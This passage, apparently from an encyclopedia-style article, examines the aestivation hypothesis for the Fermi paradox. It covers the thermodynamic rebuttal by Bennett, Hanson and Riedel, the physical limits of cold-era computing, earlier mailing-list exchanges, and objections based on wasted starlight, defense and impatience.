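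The same reasons for and against waiting apply to goals other than computation. A civilization that wanted to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art, for example, would lose negentropy to friction just as a computer loses it to errors.

### The late harvest

When the sky is much colder than the reservoir, β is so large that the other terms hardly matter, and the formula reduces to

N ≈ C T_R / (k T_f ln 2).

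The number of erasures is inversely proportional to the final temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. This result does not require a constant heat capacity. The heat capacities of real solids fall toward zero in the cold, but C T_R only stands for the heat stored in the reservoir, and the number of erasures that any amount of stored heat allows is inversely proportional to the final temperature.

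The rebuttal thus removes the penalty for early activity but does not change the value of the cold era. Hanson grants in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that an engine running between a local system and the cosmic background may work better later. Bennett and colleagues cite a lower limit of about 10^29 years on the proton's lifetime, so a civilization's matter should last until then.

The reservoir can supply work only once, and only until it reaches the temperature of the sky. Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that de Sitter radiation cannot serve as a source of work. It would warm a colder body, but cooling the body again would take more free energy than the warming could supply.

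### Limits of the model

These calculations treat the background as an infinite heat bath with a falling temperature. The real background also thins out as space expands, and Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether there would still be an incentive to wait in a more realistic cosmological model.

Their most serious doubt is that a finite region may have too few photon modes, the distinct wave patterns that radiation can form there. Heat can enter the radiation only by exciting these modes. Zibin and colleagues note that at the de Sitter temperature, the typical wavelength of the background is about the Hubble length, the distance light travels in a time 1/H, or roughly 14 billion light-years. For a sphere of that radius, the ordinary formula for thermal radiation gives an average of about 0.004 photons.

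Landauer's principle in its usual form needs a bath that can absorb kT ln 2 of heat without changing temperature. A region with less than one thermal photon can hardly serve as one, because the heat from a single erasure would exceed the energy of all the radiation in it. The gain of 10^30 would then have no clear basis. Bennett and colleagues warn that this could make both the proposal and their rebuttal irrelevant, since both concern a late bonus that might not exist. But moving entropy from a memory into matter out of equilibrium does not involve the background, so that part of the rebuttal would probably hold.

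Krauss and Starkman had already raised a related problem. They calculated that a body in an expanding universe receives only a finite number of background photons over all time, so it eventually loses thermal contact with the background. Sandberg and colleagues reply that de Sitter radiation provides a permanent bath, so this decoupling never happens. But Krauss and Starkman also point out that a body radiates very poorly once the thermal wavelength is much larger than the body. The proposed supercluster-sized civilization would be about 326 million light-years across, roughly a fortieth of the Hubble length, so it would radiate heat very poorly even into a permanent bath.

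A photon mass would have a similar effect. If photons have any mass, a body cannot emit one with less than the corresponding energy, so thermal radiation becomes negligible once kT is well below that energy. Bennett and colleagues note that experiments limit the mass to at most 10^-18 electronvolts, while the temperatures needed for the full gain correspond to about 10^-35 electronvolts. A mass just under the experimental limit would cut off thermal radiation below about 10^-14 K.

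Heat exchange also slows as the sky cools. By Sandberg and colleagues' formula, the time needed to radiate away the entropy of one bit grows as 1/T³. For their supercluster, this time is about 10^-42 seconds at 10^-8 K, but near 10^-30 K each erasure requires a pause of 100 quadrillion years.

These difficulties are severe for the factor of 10^30 but much milder for the gain of a few hundred million at 10^-8 K. At that temperature, the typical wavelength is only about 300 kilometers, and a photon mass within the experimental limit would make no difference. However, the thin ionized gas between the stars blocks waves below a certain frequency, and Zibin and colleagues cite a result by Krauss and Scherrer that this gas will eventually hide the background from observers inside galaxies. For gas like that near the Sun, the cutoff corresponds to a few times 10^-8 K, so a civilization would have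 to clear the gas away or put its radiators outside the galaxy.

Waiting also depends on insulation. A quarter of a gram of uninsulated water at 300 K would radiate about 0.1 watts. For the water to keep even half its heat for a trillion years, a civilization would have to cut that loss by a factor of about 2 × 10^16. The required factor falls in proportion to the body's width, so a planet is far easier to keep warm than a drop of water. Bennett and colleagues suggest, apparently half in jest, that a powerful civilization might convert most of its matter into dark matter for storage, because dark matter interacts so weakly that it creates very little entropy.

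The last limit they name is the finite size of atoms. Classical thermodynamics assumes that matter is infinitely divisible and that energy can move in arbitrarily small amounts, and neither assumption holds near absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues face the same problem when they estimate memory. At the de Sitter temperature, thermal noise and tunneling would allow a supercluster's matter to store about 10^75 bits, but only if each bit were lighter than an electron. With real atoms, they put the practical limit at around 10^69 bits.

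## Earlier exchanges, later replies and the effect on the Fermi paradox

When the comment appeared in 2019, Hanson had been making its central point for more than twenty years and had already raised it with Sandberg directly.

### Dai and Hanson in 1997

In a December 1997 post, Dai suggested cooling computers with black holes. Like the aestivation hypothesis, the post was partly an argument about where aliens might be. Dai wrote that if nothing else cools as efficiently, all sufficiently advanced civilizations should live near black holes. He added that this prediction would be hard to test because such civilizations would give off almost no radiation.

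Hanson replied two days later that the analysis was confused, because erasing a bit takes one bit of entropy at any temperature. Erasure might take less free energy in the cold, but a joule of free energy also provides more bits of negentropy there, and "negentropy is the real resource". Hanson still expected civilizations to want black holes. A black hole's entropy grows as the square of its mass, while the entropy of more familiar matter grows in proportion to mass, so it can take in far more entropy than anything else.

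Another subscriber, John Clark, objected that entropy is free and that a civilization must instead ration energy. On December 19 Hanson answered with a perpetual-motion argument. If erasing bits took less energy at low temperatures, a civilization could erase them in the cold and then reverse the operation somewhere hot, turning known bits back into unknown ones. It would get back more energy than it had used, and could repeat the cycle forever. Hanson concluded that erasing bits at lower temperatures has no particular advantage.

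The argument fails if both temperatures are already available. Suppose the civilization has a cold bath at T_c and a hot one at T_h. Erasing N bits in the cold takes N k T_c ln 2 of work, which enters the cold bath as heat. Randomizing the bits at T_h draws N k T_h ln 2 of heat from the hot bath and turns it into work. The net gain is

W = N k (T_h − T_c) ln 2.

Dividing this by the heat drawn from the hot bath gives an efficiency of 1 − T_c/T_h, the same as a Carnot engine's. Hanson's cycle is therefore an ordinary heat engine that uses a memory tape instead of steam. Between 300 K and 3 K it yields about 2.8 × 10^-21 J per bit. If finite bodies replace the baths, the cycle stops once they reach the same temperature.

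The perpetual-motion argument does apply to refrigerating a computer when its surroundings are all at one temperature, since the work of refrigeration cancels the gain. But Dai had pointed to a naturally cold object, and the aestivation hypothesis relies on a sky that cools by itself. Bennett and colleagues do not use the argument in 2019.

### Sandberg and Hanson in 2014

In June 2014, almost three years before the proposal's preprint, Sandberg and Hanson discussed the same question on the extropy-chat mailing list. Sandberg asked whether making one bit of negentropy didn't require kT ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. Hanson answered that energy is conserved, so nobody ever has to use it up. The formula gives the raw energy that must leave a system to lower its entropy by one bit. A civilization can, however, run out of free energy. If it is careful, it can use a given amount of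 free energy to erase the same number of bits over a wide range of temperatures.

Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, then asked how to erase a bit reversibly. He saw how to do it with a blank memory, by swapping the bit for a zero, because the entropy never leaves the system. But he did not see how to dump a bit reversibly into the cosmic background radiation, since "time reversal seems to prevent that".

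Hanson (2014) replied that the background is in effect a reservoir of negentropy, like a memory full of zeros, but the 2019 comment treats it as a bath already at maximum entropy. Sandberg's worry was justified for a cooling sky. If the sky stayed at one temperature, a civilization could take the entropy back later and recover all the work it had used, but once the sky has cooled to T_f, reversing the step recovers only kT_f ln 2 per bit.

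Sandberg also cited two papers by Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett on erasing information without using energy, and said that the first seemed to support Hanson's argument. In that paper's scheme, a store of angular momentum takes up the entropy. The 2017 proposal cites both papers for its remark that an ordered store of spins can be used to erase information. In it, Sandberg and colleagues also thank Hanson, among others, for discussion. So they knew of the negentropy argument by then, but doubted that it made much practical difference. In 2014 Sandberg had suspected that preparing material for future error correction would take more free energy now than in the far future, and the proposal leaves ordered stores out of consideration for a similar reason.

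Hanson suggested a different reason for delay. A region usually reaches its maximum entropy by forming huge black holes, which take time to build and exploit. He thought this placed the strongest limits on when civilizations would spend their negentropy. But a civilization delayed by this work would be active, not dormant.

Sandberg then raised the problem of errors. He worried that reliable reversible circuits must grow exponentially with the number of steps, so that a civilization would do better to wipe its memory fairly often. Hanson doubted that this applied to realistic machines. He argued that designers already allow for thermal noise and that the main remaining source of errors is cosmic rays, which damage one place at a time. A civilization could therefore run the same calculation in several places and take a vote. Sandberg replied that a vote among three copies erases information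 unless the machine keeps two extra bits to reconstruct the inputs. He estimated that the three copies would also produce nearly three times as many faulty bits to clean up. Hanson agreed that every error adds entropy, but thought this far better than exponential growth.

### Replies to the comment

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not seem to have published a formal reply. Their known response is the correspondence that Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, in which Sandberg confirmed the summary and he and his coauthors helped turn the argument into a model. Bennett and colleagues warn readers not to take the model as endorsed by Sandberg and his coauthors, so it remains unclear whether the three accept that their argument needs a work store that cannot absorb entropy.

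The closest thing to an answer predates the comment. In *The Aestivation hypothesis*, a Q&A on Sandberg's blog, Sandberg and Ćirković (2017) discuss using a pool of negentropy to erase information. They write that if natural pools exist, aestivation is pointless, because advanced civilizations would already be dumping their entropy there, but that no such pools are known. If matter out of equilibrium counts as one, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue, Sandberg and Ćirković's own reasoning implies that civilizations have no need to aestivate now.

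Sandberg and Ćirković consider one possible resource, the smoothness of spacetime, which matter uses up as it clumps into black holes. They reason that if it were useful, civilizations should be dumping matter into black holes on a vast scale, and nobody sees that happening. This is weak evidence, because there may be no civilizations nearby to do it.

Sandberg does not mention the comment in the newer posts above that list on his blog. He also mentions neither the comment nor aestivation in a long 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours about *Grand Futures*, his unfinished book on what physics would allow a civilization to achieve. In the interview, he says that the limit on erasing information matters much more to the book's argument than small corrections to general relativity would. Armstrong's post *Hidden universal expansion* announced the proposal, so it predates the comment.

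Two later papers mention the dispute without arguing it further or defending the original calculation. Garrett describes the case for waiting as disputed, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes criticism of aestivation "on thermodynamic and opportunity-cost grounds".

The hypothesis had spread widely before the rebuttal. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson counted at least 15 news articles about it. It kept circulating afterwards. Marginal Revolution's *Another attempt to address the Fermi paradox* (2020) quoted an account that still described the aestivation paper as accepted for publication, and Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" V* presented the hypothesis to general readers at about the same time. But a question on the forum LessWrong, *in physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*, compared the two papers and asked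 who was right.

### Active but slow civilizations

Civilizations that have no reason to aestivate may still have reason to compute slowly, because doing so reduces the energy lost to friction. A machine that takes ten times as long over each step loses a tenth as much energy to friction per step. It also performs a tenth as many steps per second, so the power it loses to friction falls to a hundredth. An active civilization could therefore be very faint.

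Errors limit how far a civilization can usefully slow down, and Hanson's advice to start early still applies to a slow one.

Slow computing can partly replace dormancy as an explanation for the silence. A civilization that also stored its waste entropy in its own matter, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel recommend, would radiate even less. But it would have the same reason to stop other losses of negentropy, and the largest of those losses are easy to see.

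### Starlight going to waste

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, rejected aestivation partly because a civilization could harness starlight now but could not plausibly recover it later. Another reader compared the universe to a leaking gas tank. Even civilizations that meant to use their hydrogen later would have to gather it now, and astronomers should see them doing so.

Sandberg and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They calculate that a star like the Sun radiates away 0.0679% of its mass over its lifetime. If a civilization can convert matter entirely into energy, letting the stars shine wastes very little. They acknowledge that a larger loss would have made it rational to stop fusion or enclose the stars, and that observations rule out either on a large scale.

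The size of the loss depends on how a civilization converts mass into energy. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that matter spiraling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release almost 40% of its mass as energy. By that standard, starlight carries away about 0.17% of the usable supply. But fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass, so a civilization limited to fusion would lose roughly a tenth of its fuel.

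Even the smallest of these figures fails the proposal's own test. Sandberg and colleagues write that aestivation makes sense only if preventing losses would take far more resources than it would save. They do not estimate the resources needed to prevent the loss of starlight, but a rough comparison is possible. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, with a mass of one kilogram per square meter, would have a total mass of about 2.8 × 10^23 kg. The Sun will radiate away 1.35 × 10^27 kg, nearly 5,000 times as much. The civilization would still have the shell's material afterwards.

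Storing the light is harder than catching it. Garrett notes that chemical storage holds only about one electronvolt per atom. At that density, storing the Sun's lifetime output would take more than 600,000 solar masses of hydrogen. A dormant civilization that wanted to save this energy would do better to stop the fusion. If the star was going to shine anyway, an active civilization could use the light as it arrived without reducing the energy available later. Over the Sun's life, that light could power about 5 × 10^66 bit erasures at today's background temperature.

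A civilization that used starlight this way would give off waste heat. Astronomers have searched for such heat for decades without a confirmed detection, but Garrett points out that nearly all the searches were sensitive mainly to structures at about 100 to 600 K, so they could have missed colder ones.

Resources are lost to black holes as well as to starlight. By the proposal's figures, about 2.5% of the matter that goes into star formation ends up in stellar black holes, where it can still supply energy but can no longer serve as building material. Preventing this would mean stopping the most massive stars from forming, and astronomers should notice the missing blue-white stars. Armstrong conceded in *Hidden universal expansion* that even a sleeping civilization should have automated systems collecting intergalactic gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies. Sandberg and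 Ćirković report no sign that anyone is preventing such losses. They conclude that aestivating civilizations, if there are any, either hoard modest amounts or care more about spreading widely than about keeping everything.

The rebuttal makes these observations harder to explain, because it implies that active civilizations would have the same motive to conserve. Bennett and colleagues even hope that a civilization in control of all accessible matter would preserve a few stars as a "grand public art project". On either theory, a sky full of ordinary stars suggests that no civilization trying to maximize computation controls this part of the universe.

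### Defense and impatience

Hanson also argues that civilizations would need to stay substantially active to watch for attacks and respond to them. Garrett makes the milder point that aestivation still requires equipment for monitoring, maintenance and computation in the present.

Sandberg and colleagues agree that a sleeping civilization needs guards, but they think the guards could be almost invisible. Redundant machines can replace one another as they fail, and a system that slowly keeps adding backups has a nonzero chance of lasting forever. Attackers from outside would have to carry their equipment across enormous distances. A newcomer inside the territory would face reinforcements from a surrounding region that grows as the square of the time. Neither side estimates how much power an adequate defense would use. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against complete dormancy than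 against invisibility, especially since interstellar distances would usually give even slow guards years to react.

Sandberg and Ćirković suggest that humans could test the aestivation hypothesis by starting to build self-replicating probes, which the guards of any aestivating civilization nearby ought to stop. They note that this experiment "may of course be rather dangerous".

Another objection is that a civilization may value results more if they come sooner. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that a civilization could include the risk of attack in its discount rate. A LessWrong user argued that a future AI might need its results early to control the fate of the universe, though another user doubted that this would take more computing than a single star system could supply. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a sleeping civilization would not experience the wait, and that an advanced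 civilization has mostly "seen it all" and misses little by skipping the present era. They add that while it makes sense to discount the price of commodities, it may not make sense to discount well-being itself.

These are good reasons to be patient, but not to be idle if early activity leaves the later harvest intact. Survival is also uncertain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg says that the lifespans of historical civilizations best fit a risk of collapse that stays constant with age. A constant risk works like a constant discount rate. Mature civilizations might be far safer than historical ones, but even a risk of one in a trillion per year would leave only about a one-in-four chance of surviving the 1.4 trillion years until the sky stops cooling. A gain of 10^30 would still justify the gamble of waiting, but a civilization that can have both the early activity and the late harvest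 doesn't need to take it.

Other explanations for the silence do not depend on aestivation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests that a civilization could do most of its computing in a few efficient places while sending nearby stars inconspicuous probes that take few resources to build. Sandberg never considered aestivation the most likely explanation. In 2017 he wrote that aliens probably do not exist or are very far away. In the 2023 interview he said he was "rather fond of" Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which expanding civilizations fill the space they reach and prevent new ones from arising there. A young species like humanity would therefore be in a region they had not yet reached.
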